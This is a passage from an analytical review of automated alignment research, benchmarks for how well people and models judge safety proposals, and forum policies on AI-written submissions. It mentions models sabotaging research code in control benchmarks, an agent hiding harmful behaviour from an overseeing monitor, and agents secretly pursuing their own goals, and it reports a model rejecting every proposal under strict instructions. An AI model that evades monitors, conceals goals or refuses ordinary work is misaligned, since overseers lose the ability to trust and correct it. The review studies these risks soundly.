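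These results come from a few runs, at most one per level of direction on each benchmark. The detailed direction also included a selection of sources, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed. Still, the person supplied relevant documents and specific decisions about what to do with them, which a job title doesn't provide.

Li and colleagues' results fit the August finding that human ideas didn't help. Once people had built good tests, agents could search for methods by themselves, but the October agents were much less successful at building the tests. Wen and colleagues had expected this, writing that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less direction as models improve.

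### Safety questions without a score

Other researchers have begun to extend this work. *ReSI* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly looks for weaknesses in a model's safety, develops training to correct them, and applies a fixed check to every update. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) has 20 tasks in which an agent designs experiments to find which of a model's internal features correspond to a given concept. Both still depend on measurements that people specified in advance.

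Chen and colleagues first published their report as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which matters for containment. If a failure is new, or so rare that nobody has built a test for it, the agents have nothing to improve. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, which would make it impractical to try 150 methods in two days. Neither study had agents try to prove a theorem about safety or work out which threats a laboratory should prepare for.

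Chen and colleagues also say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, where Bowkis and colleagues warn that people may fail to notice an agent's mistakes. Weak-to-strong supervision is meant to address that problem, but the researchers in the April experiment could measure success only because they had the correct labels. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would not have those labels.

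Agents could already work on some parts of containment the way they worked on sycophancy. Chen and colleagues suggest having them develop better protocols for monitoring an untrusted AI system, using benchmarks in which a model tries to sabotage research code. An agent could try hundreds of protocols and measure how many sabotage attempts each one catches.

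## How well people and models judge safety proposals

When no benchmark can score a containment proposal, someone has to read and judge it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well people and models judge AI safety research proposals. They collected pairs of proposals in which an experienced researcher clearly preferred one, then checked how often other researchers and 19 models preferred the same one.

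### Proposals from a persona prompt

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to each proposal. Baig and colleagues then dropped poor questions and added some of their own, which left them with 45. One was how to anticipate attacks that a monitoring system's designers had never thought to test.

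The model then wrote 80 short proposals for each question, with the instruction "You are an alignment researcher brainstorming research directions". The same model, acting as an expert grader, cut these to 20. An AI agent chose three of the 20, favouring variety and similarity to the human proposals, and the model rewrote each one in 200 to 250 words. This left 135 proposals in total.

Ten raters with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 2 was surprisingly good for a model but weak for a person, a 3 was an idea a trainee researcher might pitch, and a 5 was at the level of an experienced full-time researcher. The 1,071 scores averaged about 2.5. Only 14% of them were a 4 or 5, even though the proposals were the best three of 80 attempts.

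These scores don't show what the persona contributed, because Baig and colleagues never removed it. In a separate comparison, raters preferred proposals from this procedure about half the time, both against proposals Opus 4.6 wrote without the procedure and against paraphrased human proposals. But the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the comparison might have missed even a substantial difference in quality.

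### How agreement rose from 53% to 77%

Four raters independently scored the proposals for each question and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each rater's preferences with those of the two raters in the other pair, because two raters who had just talked to each other might agree for that reason alone.

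| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only for strong-confidence preferences after discussion, so Baig and colleagues excluded the rest. The 68% figure comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 points.

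Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so the discussions seem to have done more than average two opinions. Sometimes they corrected a mistake. A language model sorted the causes of 129 disagreements and attributed 17% to a rater misreading the proposal and 9% to a rater not knowing about earlier work. Other disagreements were harder to resolve by talking. In 23% of the 129, the raters had different expectations about how a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

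The researchers then kept only pairs that the same confident rater had scored at least two points apart. They included pairs of proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more to choose from. Among those, the two-point rule raised agreement from 64% to 79%. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and other raters' scores agreed with its labels 77% of the time.

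This estimate may be slightly low, because the scores for the two proposals in a pair often came from different people, one of whom might have scored more generously. On the 50 pairs where another rater had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.

Most of the rise from 53% to 77% came from leaving out the pairs on which the raters disagreed most, so it doesn't mean that they became much better at judging ordinary proposals. After discussion, they were strongly confident in only 65 of 353 preferences, and their agreement on the rest was no better than chance. One experienced researcher's opinion of a persona's proposal may therefore be a poor guide to what another would think.

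### The models' results

The models saw both proposals and the raters' scoring guide, and estimated how likely each proposal was to be preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%.

For a model that guesses, the 95% margin of error on 92 pairs is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{92}}\approx10\text{ points}$$

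Guessing would therefore usually give a score between 40% and 60%, and almost every model's result is in that range. Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, is at the upper edge, but if all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60%. The true range is somewhat wider because many pairs share a proposal.

There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs that remained after the researchers removed the four most common proposals. Human agreement on those pairs was only about 70%, and 52 pairs are too few to show that the eight-point gap between the two scores is real. On the full benchmark, the gap between Fable 5 and the raters is 17 points, or about two and a half standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance.

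Baig and colleagues also varied the role they gave the model. In one version, the model had to predict a particular rater's verdict, and in the other it gave its own opinion as an "expert AI-alignment research mentor". Accuracy averaged about 52% across the 19 models in both versions. Opus 5 did 11 points better as the mentor and Sonnet 5 did six points worse, but changes of that size could easily be noise. Neither version is a no-persona baseline, because both gave the model a person to play or imitate.

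Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered its question. The scoring guide asked raters not to do this, since all the proposals answered their questions well enough. When two proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied mainly on how well each one answered it. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on these pairs, though there were only 18 such pairs.

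The models also gave weight to the wrong qualities. Their preferences closely followed their ratings of which project was more important, but those ratings had little to do with the raters' preferences. The models' novelty ratings predicted the raters' preferences better, but hardly affected which project the models chose.

### What agreement leaves out

Agreement with a rater is different from being right about a proposal, and nobody carried these projects out. If two raters each identify the better proposal with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

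$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

77% agreement would then mean that each rater is right about 87% of the time, and 53% agreement would mean 62%. But if both raters share a mistaken belief about how AI systems will behave, they can be wrong every time and still agree. All ten raters came from a fellowship programme and a research centre in the same field, and one rater supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark may partly measure the taste of a small community.

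There is also a little evidence from a real decision. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues submitted two AI-written proposals to the fellowship's project selection meeting without telling the selectors that AI had written them. They had picked the two from 40 proposals about controlling AI systems that might be hostile. One proposed testing whether an AI agent could hide harmful behaviour from a second model that summarised the agent's reasoning for overseers. It ranked 37th out of 74, and the other ranked last.

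Nobody noticed that a model had written the proposals. Baig and colleagues see this partly as evidence that models can write good proposals and partly as a limitation of quick reviews. The middling rank shows that a selected AI proposal can compete with human ones when reviewers judge only the written proposal. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, however, the scores for written proposals barely predicted how well the projects turned out.

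### Tests of novelty, soundness and feasibility

Larger tests of LLM judges use machine learning papers, which conference reviewers have already judged. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a major conference. Seven models received each idea with abstracts of related work and rated its novelty from 1 to 5.

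None of the models correctly identified any of the ideas that reviewers had scored 1, meaning not novel. The best models were off by 0.93 points on average, while a judge that answered 3 every time would have been off by 0.86. Yet the models' explanations covered most of the points that reviewers made. A user who asks a model whether a containment idea is new may therefore get a relevant, well-informed explanation but the wrong verdict.

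Models also approve too many unsound proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the results from 1,099 ICLR submissions and asked twelve models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. On average, the models approved 92% of the proposals that reviewers considered sound and 74% of those that reviewers considered unsound.

The researchers then told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 20%, but approval of sound ones also fell, to 36%. The gap between the two rates was 18 points with the ordinary instructions and 16 with the strict ones, so on average strictness didn't help the models tell sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate. An adversarial persona could likewise raise more objections without judging proposals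 any better.

Reviewers had seen the results when they scored these papers, which might have affected their opinion of the plans. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of those that the researchers considered unsound. GPT-5.4 did catch flaws that were more obvious than these. Its approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when Ho and colleagues paired sound proposals with experiments that plainly didn't match the hypothesis.

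Feasibility is also hard to judge. In Ideation Arena-Eval, Chen and colleagues asked 14 models to predict which of two proposals computer scientists had preferred. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 73% of the time about overall quality and 65% of the time about feasibility. Guessing would score 52% on feasibility, and only three models exceeded 60%.

The experts' disagreements with one another limit how well any judge could do. They agreed 57% of the time about overall quality and 54% about feasibility, though this measure treats ties differently from the one used for the models. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best LLM judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. An average is less noisy than one person's scores, so a third expert as consistent as the first two would correlate with it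 at about 0.63. The judges may therefore be slightly worse than another expert, but 50 proposals are too few to tell.

### Why some tests give better results

Models did much better on two other benchmarks. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3.7 Flash's novelty ratings with reviewers' comments on 600 papers. Among papers whose reviewers had discussed the novelty of the problem or method, the model's ratings were within one point of the reviewers' view 94% to 97% of the time. In *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 picked the idea with the higher reviewer rating in 82% of 269 pairs.

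The contrast with RINoBench comes partly from how each benchmark counts success. Being within one point on a five-point scale is easy when most scores are near the middle. A judge that always answered 3 would be within one point for 82% of RINoBench's test ideas. In AlphaIdeaBench, Gemini's ratings exactly matched the reviewers' view for only 43% to 58% of papers.

The reviewers in AlphaIdeaBench didn't score these kinds of novelty either. Gemini turned their comments into scores, then separately rated the papers based on their titles and abstracts, so the way it uses the scale could affect both sets of scores. This probably doesn't fully explain why the two sets agree, because GPT-5 mini's ratings were also within one point of the comment-based scores on 82% to 95% of papers. Zhou and colleagues had no human scores to check the judge's feasibility ratings against, and those ratings were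 close to the maximum for most systems.

The 82% in LigBench is harder to dismiss. Its papers ranged from rejected submissions to the most highly rated ones, and GPT-5 made most of its mistakes on pairs with nearly equal ratings. The proposals in TASTE probably differed less in quality, because they came from one model, had passed the same filters and followed the same format. The two-point rule doesn't fully correct for this, because a gap in one rater's scores may reflect that rater's taste rather than a difference in quality.

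Models may also have memorized the conference papers or their public reviews. Ho and colleagues found little sign of this in their own data, but they didn't test GPT-5. Neither LigBench nor AlphaIdeaBench tests whether a model can judge a new proposal for containing a system that doesn't exist yet. TASTE comes closest to testing this, though it is small.

### The argument that approval can mislead

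Bowkis and colleagues argue that poor judgement could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI system even if no AI agent sabotages the research. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps make the next one safe. At each stage, people and agents combine their research into an estimate of how likely the next agent is to be secretly pursuing goals of its own. The argument has five steps:

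1. The estimate depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, such as judging what tests on weaker models imply about a more capable one.
2. Developers train agents partly on human approval. When people consistently overlook a certain kind of mistake, this training doesn't discourage it. The mistakes that remain are therefore the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.
3. Agents make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might put a test of hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the researchers are looking for. Later agents may also use arguments that people can't follow.
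4. Errors are correlated. Copies of an agent share their training, so ten papers may all rest on the same false assumption. Treating them as ten independent pieces of evidence makes the estimate too confident, even if each paper is accurate about its own uncertainty.
5. In most sciences, later failures expose such errors. Here, the first clear failure could be a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks well the first time, and that more training on human approval can't ensure this. One alternative is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, but checking whether it does requires a way to grade the harder tasks. Another is to break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can check, but some of those would still be difficult, and someone would have to combine them without counting the same evidence twice.

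The studies of judges support only part of this argument. They show that expert opinions are noisy, but TASTE can't distinguish noise from a bias that experts share, because nobody knows which proposals were really better. The execution study gives better evidence of bias, since AI ideas lost about three times as many points as human ideas once reviewers saw results. Experts don't always favour AI ideas, though. In a later blind review by Zhong and colleagues, they rated written AI proposals below human papers.

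### A panel of personas

When one model reviews a containment proposal as a security engineer, a sceptic and an alignment researcher, correlated errors reduce the benefit of using three roles. If each reviewer misses a particular flaw 20% of the time, three independent reviewers would all miss it in $0.2^3=0.8\%$ of cases. Three roles that share all the model's blind spots would all miss it in 20% of cases, as often as a single reviewer.

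The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which the roles either all catch the flaw or all miss it because they are the same model, and let their errors be independent in the rest. Then

$$P(\text{all three miss it})=c\times0.2+(1-c)\times0.2^3$$

With $c=0.5$, all three miss the flaw 10.4% of the time, 13 times as often as independent reviewers would. Even with $c=0.1$, they all miss it 2.7% of the time. Adding more roles hardly helps, because the first term doesn't depend on the number of roles. With $c=0.5$, a hundred roles would still all miss the flaw 10% of the time.

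None of these studies measured $c$ for personas. Deng and colleagues found that different personas lead a model to propose more varied ideas, but the same personas might still overlook the same flaws in someone else's proposal. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, especially if they trained together and read the same papers.

A miss rate of 20% may also be too optimistic. If each reviewer approved 74% of unsound proposals, as the average model did in Ho and colleagues' test, three independent reviewers would all approve $0.74^3\approx41\%$ of them. Approvals from three personas of the same model are even weaker evidence, no matter how different their reviews sound.

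### Replies to the argument

People also seek approval, share assumptions and miss errors for years. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has these weaknesses but expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. Their point about unfamiliar mistakes could also be a reason to combine human and model reviewers. If people and models tend to make different mistakes, a person may catch what a model misses, and a mixed panel would have a lower $c$ than three personas of one model.

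Another reply is that judges can improve with training. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of conference papers, and its accuracy at picking the higher-rated idea rose from 51% to 71%. That would be useful for sorting many proposals, but the model learned to predict what reviewers approve of, including any mistakes they share, so the training doesn't solve the problem in the second step.

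A more practical answer is to start with failures that researchers can already measure. In Anthropic's August study, agents reduced ten such failures, and researchers confirmed improvements with tests the agents never saw, so nobody had to decide in advance which proposals sounded best. Carlsmith hopes that enough of this work would improve people's judgement of harder research, but it is useful even if that never happens.

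Bowkis and colleagues point out that measurable work also requires judgement, though they don't object to agents doing it. Somebody has to choose which behaviours to test and decide whether a better score means a safer system. If agents eventually design the measures too, a flaw in one measure could affect all the research that relies on it. Starting with measurable failures therefore postpones the difficult judgements, which gives people time to find better ways of making them.

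Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying those judgements on problems with known answers. Researchers could give non-experts a task that experts can grade, and see which kinds of AI assistance bring their answers closer to the experts'. They could also use research finished after a model's training data ended, so that the model can't know the results. Or one team could have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Researchers could run a similar test on a panel of personas by planting flaws in sound proposals and counting how often every persona misses the same flaw.

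## What reaches research forums and preprint servers

People also use language models for safety research outside experiments, and many send the results to LessWrong. A moderator reads every new user's first submission before it appears. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that since 2023 the moderators have kept a public list of the submissions they reject, usually with a reason. The list and the moderators' comments give some idea of what people submit when no researcher selects the proposals.

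### LessWrong's rules on AI text

LessWrong's moderators adopted their first policy on AI-written text in March 2025. New users couldn't include any in their first submission. Established users could use a model as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. The rough guide was to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word proposal. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice, this amounted to a ban on AI-written text, which the moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users but not on established ones. Gwern, in *LLM Acceptable Use Policy*, similarly suggests requiring a human to improve AI text before posting it, unless the point is to show what a model writes.

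In March 2026, the moderators replaced this policy. Text that a model wrote or substantially edited must now go in a labelled block that names the model, even if a person revised it afterwards. Lightly edited text and a person's own account of research that a model helped with need no label. Software rejects posts with too much text outside the blocks that seems to be AI-written, including posts by established users. New users can use the blocks too, but a first post made up mostly of AI text is unlikely to be approved.

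The moderators adopted the new policy mainly because they treat a post as its author's testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may have to admit that a model wrote the sentence and that they don't really believe it. Another moderator cared more about readers' attention, because posting a statement implies that it is worth reading. Neither reason assumes the model's ideas are wrong. A user could get a containment proposal from a model with a researcher's persona, check it, explain it in their own words and post it without a label.

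Moderators' workload also affects what gets through. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, a moderator wrote that some AI submissions were about as good as the worst quarter of LessWrong's content. But that quarter was already below the standard the moderators wanted, and they let it through only because checking it properly would take too long.

### Submissions and rejections

In July 2025, the moderator Raemon estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an emergent, recursive process they had discovered while talking to a model. By a colleague's count, there were about eight a day in the previous month, up from less than one a day earlier. The moderators usually had about 30 new users to review each morning, and Raemon thought they rejected more than half, probably more than three-quarters, for "slop", or worthless AI text. These figures are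 rough because, as Raemon noted, reviews sometimes piled up and the higher figure might combine several kinds of submission.

LessWrong probably receives more than its share of such posts. One reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this kind of idea, and their suggestions included LessWrong every time.

The submissions from 2025 had a lot in common. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay for people whose posts had been rejected, describes users who believe they and a chatbot have found a new framework for AI alignment, often involving evolution or recursion. The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax adds in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025) that these supposed breakthroughs often combine several fields, invent terminology and use words like "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence". The terms are often too vague to yield a testable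 prediction.

For example, the rejected post *Is Intelligence a Process Rather Than an Entity* presents intelligence as a flow that arises from connections and recursion, and describes "fractal cognition" at every scale from neurons to societies. It argues that this should change how people approach artificial general intelligence. It lists three key ideas, none of which leads to a test.

By March 2026, Raemon was seeing fewer posts of this kind and more that looked like machine learning research. In a typical one, the author and ChatGPT had spent months on experiments such as removing parts of a network to see how its behaviour changed. The author often admitted having no expertise in machine learning. These posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting, and the moderators disagreed about whether a few were legitimate. The newer submissions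 are harder to reject on sight, but it's less clear that they contain better research.

A rejection doesn't prove that an idea is unsound. LessWrong rejected one post, according to its notice, because it fell short of the site's standard for writing about AI and wasn't clearly the work of a human. The second reason can apply even to a post with a good idea. Moderators also reject posts that ignore earlier discussion or take too long to reach their point.

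A user in the discussion of eggsyntax's essay asked several models to assess three rejected posts. The models found serious faults in the first, including in its mathematics, and described the third as closer to amateur philosophy than to science. They gave conflicting assessments of the second, a plan to reach artificial general intelligence by combining existing techniques, which the user found full of jargon but not obviously nonsense. The public list therefore probably contains a good deal of imitation research, along with some proposals that nobody has examined closely enough to classify.

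### The argument over automated alignment research

One critic of the 2026 policy argued that it would discourage people from trying to automate alignment research. An author would have to produce good research with a model and then persuade people to read it despite the label. The critic thought producing good research should be enough, particularly since the people best at guiding models may not be those LessWrong already trusts. The policy would put work that someone spent weeks guiding an AI agent to produce in the same category as text from a single careless prompt. The critic suggested judging posts by their content, or giving established users a kind of credit that they would lose by repeatedly posting bad AI text.

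A moderator replied that authors were free to use models for the research itself, and that the new rules were more permissive than the old ones. The moderator also asked the critic to look through the rejected posts and consider whether unlabelled AI text would improve the signal-to-noise ratio. The moderator said models couldn't yet produce useful alignment research on their own, at least not cheaply enough to make an expert's checking and writing a minor cost. If that changed, the moderator expected that AI companies would probably produce the first such research, and that people would have to rethink much more than a forum's rules.

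Part of this disagreement is about numbers. If it takes a moderator time $t$ to judge a submission, and a fraction $g$ of submissions are worth publishing, then the time spent for each good post is

$$\frac{t}{g}$$

Suppose that moderators take ten minutes to judge each submission. If 1 in 10 submissions is good, they spend an average of 100 minutes for each good post they find. If 1 in 200 is good, they spend more than 33 hours. A rule that makes sense when 1 in 200 is good could keep out good research when 1 in 10 is, so the moderators would need to revisit it as models improve.

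Anthropic's August study of automated researchers fits the moderator's guess that AI companies would be the first to get useful research from models. It also weakens the claim that models can't do such research on their own, although people chose the problems and built the tests. The rules would have had little effect on that study, because researchers who write their own report don't have to label it. They matter most to an unknown author who has a sound proposal but depends on a model to write it up.

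### The EA Forum and SocArXiv

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its moderators first asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Some people who had used AI only for research added needless warnings, while others posted careless AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026, the forum therefore replaced disclosure with automatic labels based on Pangram, a program that detects AI text. A post gets either no label or one of three, which range from "Partly AI-written" to a label for posts written almost entirely by AI. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabelled. Authors can dispute a label.

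This leaves more of the decision to readers than LessWrong's automatic rejections do. The moderators didn't want a ban because some writers find models very helpful for expressing their ideas. But the moderators had seen many posts that looked worth reading and turned out to contain no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth. They can make such posts less visible by moving them to the author's personal blog. In an earlier discussion, *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, the head of the team that runs the site mentioned a post whose author had used a model mostly to write up their own ideas, and might never have written it otherwise.

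One user pointed out that a label based on wording misses a more serious problem, because someone who accepts a model's mistaken research and describes it in their own words gets no label. Someone who checks every step but keeps the model's sentences does get one. Another user wanted the labels anyway, because readers can judge an argument for themselves but can't tell whose words they are reading.

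In November 2025, SocArXiv, a server where social scientists share papers, stopped accepting most new papers about AI for about three months. The pause covered papers that tested or proposed models and theories about the future of AI, whether or not AI had written them. The moderators still considered some empirical social science about AI case by case. Philip Cohen, SocArXiv's director, says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, send authors elsewhere and allow time to write a policy. Under the policy that followed, people make the decisions without deferring to automated systems. This avoids an arms race with detection software, but it relies on human judgement, which the more polished submissions on LessWrong had already strained.

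The pause shows that moderators can receive so many papers on a subject that they turn away good and bad ones alike. It is therefore weak evidence about the quality of AI-written safety research.

### Researchers' accounts of working with models

In spring 2024, the alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote in *LLMs for Alignment Research* that models helped him with programming but gave him "garbage" when he asked about technical alignment. His alignment research is mathematical and philosophical, and most of his experience was with versions of Claude before Claude 3.

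Demski found the contrast puzzling, because both tasks involve turning an informal description into a formal one. When a model wrote bad code, he could keep pointing out the problems until the program worked. In conversations about alignment, the model enthusiastically agreed with him and repeated his points. When it attempted more structured reasoning, it was usually wrong. It also kept proposing Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic had used to train Claude, as the answer to whatever alignment problem they were discussing.

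He thought mathematical philosophy might be harder than code and less common in models' training data, but he considered neither a full explanation. Another possible explanation was that models help beginners more than experts, and he was a better safety researcher than programmer. If so, a less experienced researcher might have found the same alignment answers useful, or might have missed their flaws.

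Demski already found Claude 3 somewhat better in 2024, and models have improved a lot since. In September 2025, eggsyntax reported leading a team whose experiments showed that models could propose and test hypotheses in simple invented scientific domains. In the 2026 debate, a LessWrong moderator was sure that models had done much of the work behind a recent empirical study by the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Like Anthropic's two studies, the last two examples involve experiments, so they don't show whether models have caught up on the conceptual work that Demski found disappointing.

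Such accounts also depend on how well people judge their own results. One LessWrong user dictated drafts of a long series of posts, had Claude clean up the transcripts and noticed no loss of quality. The user later reread the transcripts, found them "basically useless" and started rewriting everything by hand. They mostly blamed the lack of detail in their own dictation. Another user posted a comment by Claude Opus 4.6 as a better version of their own. After other people called it empty, the user read it more carefully and agreed.

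### Skilled users and hidden prompts

Submissions show what people choose to send, which may differ greatly from the best that models can produce. Skilled users discard most of their failures, and their successes may not look like AI text. Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of neural networks, often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini rewrite it in Nanda's style, and edits the result. Four popular posts that Nanda wrote with substantial AI help scored 0.0 on LessWrong's AI-text detector, and the moderators did not object to them.

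Suppose, with invented numbers, that beginners submit 290 AI-written posts, one of which is good, and skilled users submit 10, eight of which are good. If moderators recognise only the beginners' posts as AI-written, they will count one good AI-written post in 290, or 0.3%. The true share is nine in 300, or 3%, and skilled users succeed 80% of the time. The moderators could be right about every post they recognise and still not know what a skilled user can achieve.

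Unsound work can also get through. LessWrong's moderators featured a post on solar storms whose author had used models for research. A reader later showed it to an expert, who reportedly found most of its plasma physics wrong. One moderator conceded that the post probably had more errors than they would have wanted, but thought its main argument held and doubted that using models was the real problem.

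Persona prompts are almost impossible to identify in this evidence, because authors rarely include their prompts. Raemon noticed one common role in the 2025 submissions, but it was an AI becoming aware of itself, not an alignment researcher. A model can also take on a role that nobody assigned. According to *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*, a model that infers the user wants to be a serious researcher will respond like a successful researcher's assistant in a film. A rejected framework may therefore sound like the work of an expert persona even if its author never asked for one.

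LessWrong's moderators have considered letting authors attach the prompt to a block of AI text. That would reveal some of the personas people use, but it wouldn't show whether the personas helped unless there was also output produced without a persona for comparison.

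## How to test a persona-written containment proposal

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of safety research produced by models with and without a safety researcher's persona. One of the nearest experiments, *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), gives a model roles such as mother and school principal to make the model itself behave more safely. Another, *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), compares ideas from models with and without personas, but on general creative tasks. Teams of GPT-4.1 agents that shared a persona scored lower for novelty than teams without one (0.46 against 0.54) but higher for usefulness (0.59 against 0.53), so a single overall score could hide both differences.

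### Designing the missing comparison

An experimenter would collect a large set of containment problems and have one version of one model write proposals for them under four conditions:

- no role, only the problem and some background documents
- an expert role, which adds "You are a senior alignment researcher"
- a critic role, which adds "You are a hostile reviewer of containment proposals"
- no role, but a list of requirements: state the threat, compare the idea with current practice, list the assumptions and name a result that would refute the claim

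The test includes a prompt that lists what the user wants because assigning a role may only be an indirect way of asking for the same things. If the expert role produces better results than the bare prompt but worse results than the list, users should list what they want instead of assigning a role.

A fifth condition could assign an unrelated role of the same length. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) used this control in 480 coding runs, comparing two software engineer personas with a research librarian persona and with no persona. One engineer's biography mentioned that his code tends to be short, so any difference in code length might come from that remark rather than his profession. The expert role for containment should therefore include no hints about format or content. It should also be brief, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that even irrelevant names and colours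 could lower accuracy.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the documents, tools, token limit and number of attempts. In every condition, the model should draft a proposal, look for faults in it and revise it once. Otherwise the critic role might win only because its prompt was the only one that led the model to criticise its draft. If the experimenter keeps the best of several drafts, the number of drafts and the selection rule must also be the same.

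Reviewers would then compare two proposals for the same problem, each from a different condition. Before the reviewers see the proposals, another model would rewrite both in one format and at a similar length, and remove any mention of a role. Someone would check that the rewriting didn't add an idea or repair a mistake. The order within each pair should be random. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, model judges changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and people may have a similar bias.

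Reviewers should choose the better proposal, score each one separately for novelty, soundness and usefulness, and guess which prompt produced it. If they often guess correctly, the rewriting hasn't hidden the style well enough. The experimenter should also measure how varied each condition's proposals are, since variety was the clearest benefit of personas in Deng and colleagues' work.

### How many judgements the comparison needs

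Suppose that the expert role really produces the better proposal in 60% of pairs. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the role makes no difference. If $p$ is the share of pairs that the expert role wins, the number of judgements needed is about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

For $p=0.6$, this gives 194.

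That figure assumes reviewers never make mistakes. If each judgement is right with probability $a$, the expert role wins a smaller share of the comparisons:

$$p_{\text{observed}}=0.6a+0.4(1-a)$$

With $a=0.77$, the observed share falls to 55.4% and the number of judgements needed rises to about 670. The 77% is the agreement between raters in TASTE, used here only as an illustration. The table also includes 87% and 62%, the accuracies that 77% and 53% agreement would imply if raters' mistakes were independent.

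| Chance that a judgement is right | Observed wins for the expert role | Judgements needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 60.0% | 194 |
| 87% | 57.4% | 360 |
| 77% | 55.4% | 670 |
| 62% | 52.4% | 3,400 |

Baig and colleagues gave their raters 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or 12 minutes for a pair. At that speed, 670 judgements take 134 hours, or about 223 if the reviewers also discuss the proposals, as Baig's raters did. A research group could spend that long, but a user who wants to know whether a favourite prompt works could not. Smaller effects require far more judgements. If the expert role wins only 52% of the time, even perfect reviewers would have to make about 4,900.

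The formula also assumes independent judgements, and several judgements about the same containment problem are not independent. Wharton found that a persona can greatly raise or lower accuracy on individual questions even when the average hardly moves. With $m$ pairs per problem and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With five pairs per problem and a correlation of 0.1, the number of judgements needed rises from 670 to about 940, spread over 188 problems. Adding pairs can't make up for too few problems. With 45 problems, as in TASTE, and the same correlation, even an unlimited number of pairs would be equivalent to at most $45/0.1=450$ independent judgements.

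When Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews in their execution study as independent, human ideas scored significantly higher than AI ideas on four of five measures. When they counted each of the 43 projects once, none of the differences was significant.

The experimenter should also name the main comparison in advance, presumably the expert role against no role. Testing the expert role, the critic role and the list separately against the bare prompt creates three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance threshold among the three tests corrects for this, but raises the required sample size from 670 to nearly 900 for each comparison.

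Even if reviewers clearly prefer the expert role's proposals, they can share a mistake. The experimenter should therefore have engineers carry out a random sample of proposals from each condition, without telling them which prompt produced each one. The experiment also needs a rule limiting changes to the proposals, because a good engineer may improve a bad proposal while implementing it, and the results would then reflect the engineer's skill. Si and colleagues banned changes to the method and enforced the ban by reviewing every change that participants wanted to make. Chen and colleagues told their agents to implement a human idea faithfully and measure it before trying to improve it.

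### Restating one proposal in plain words

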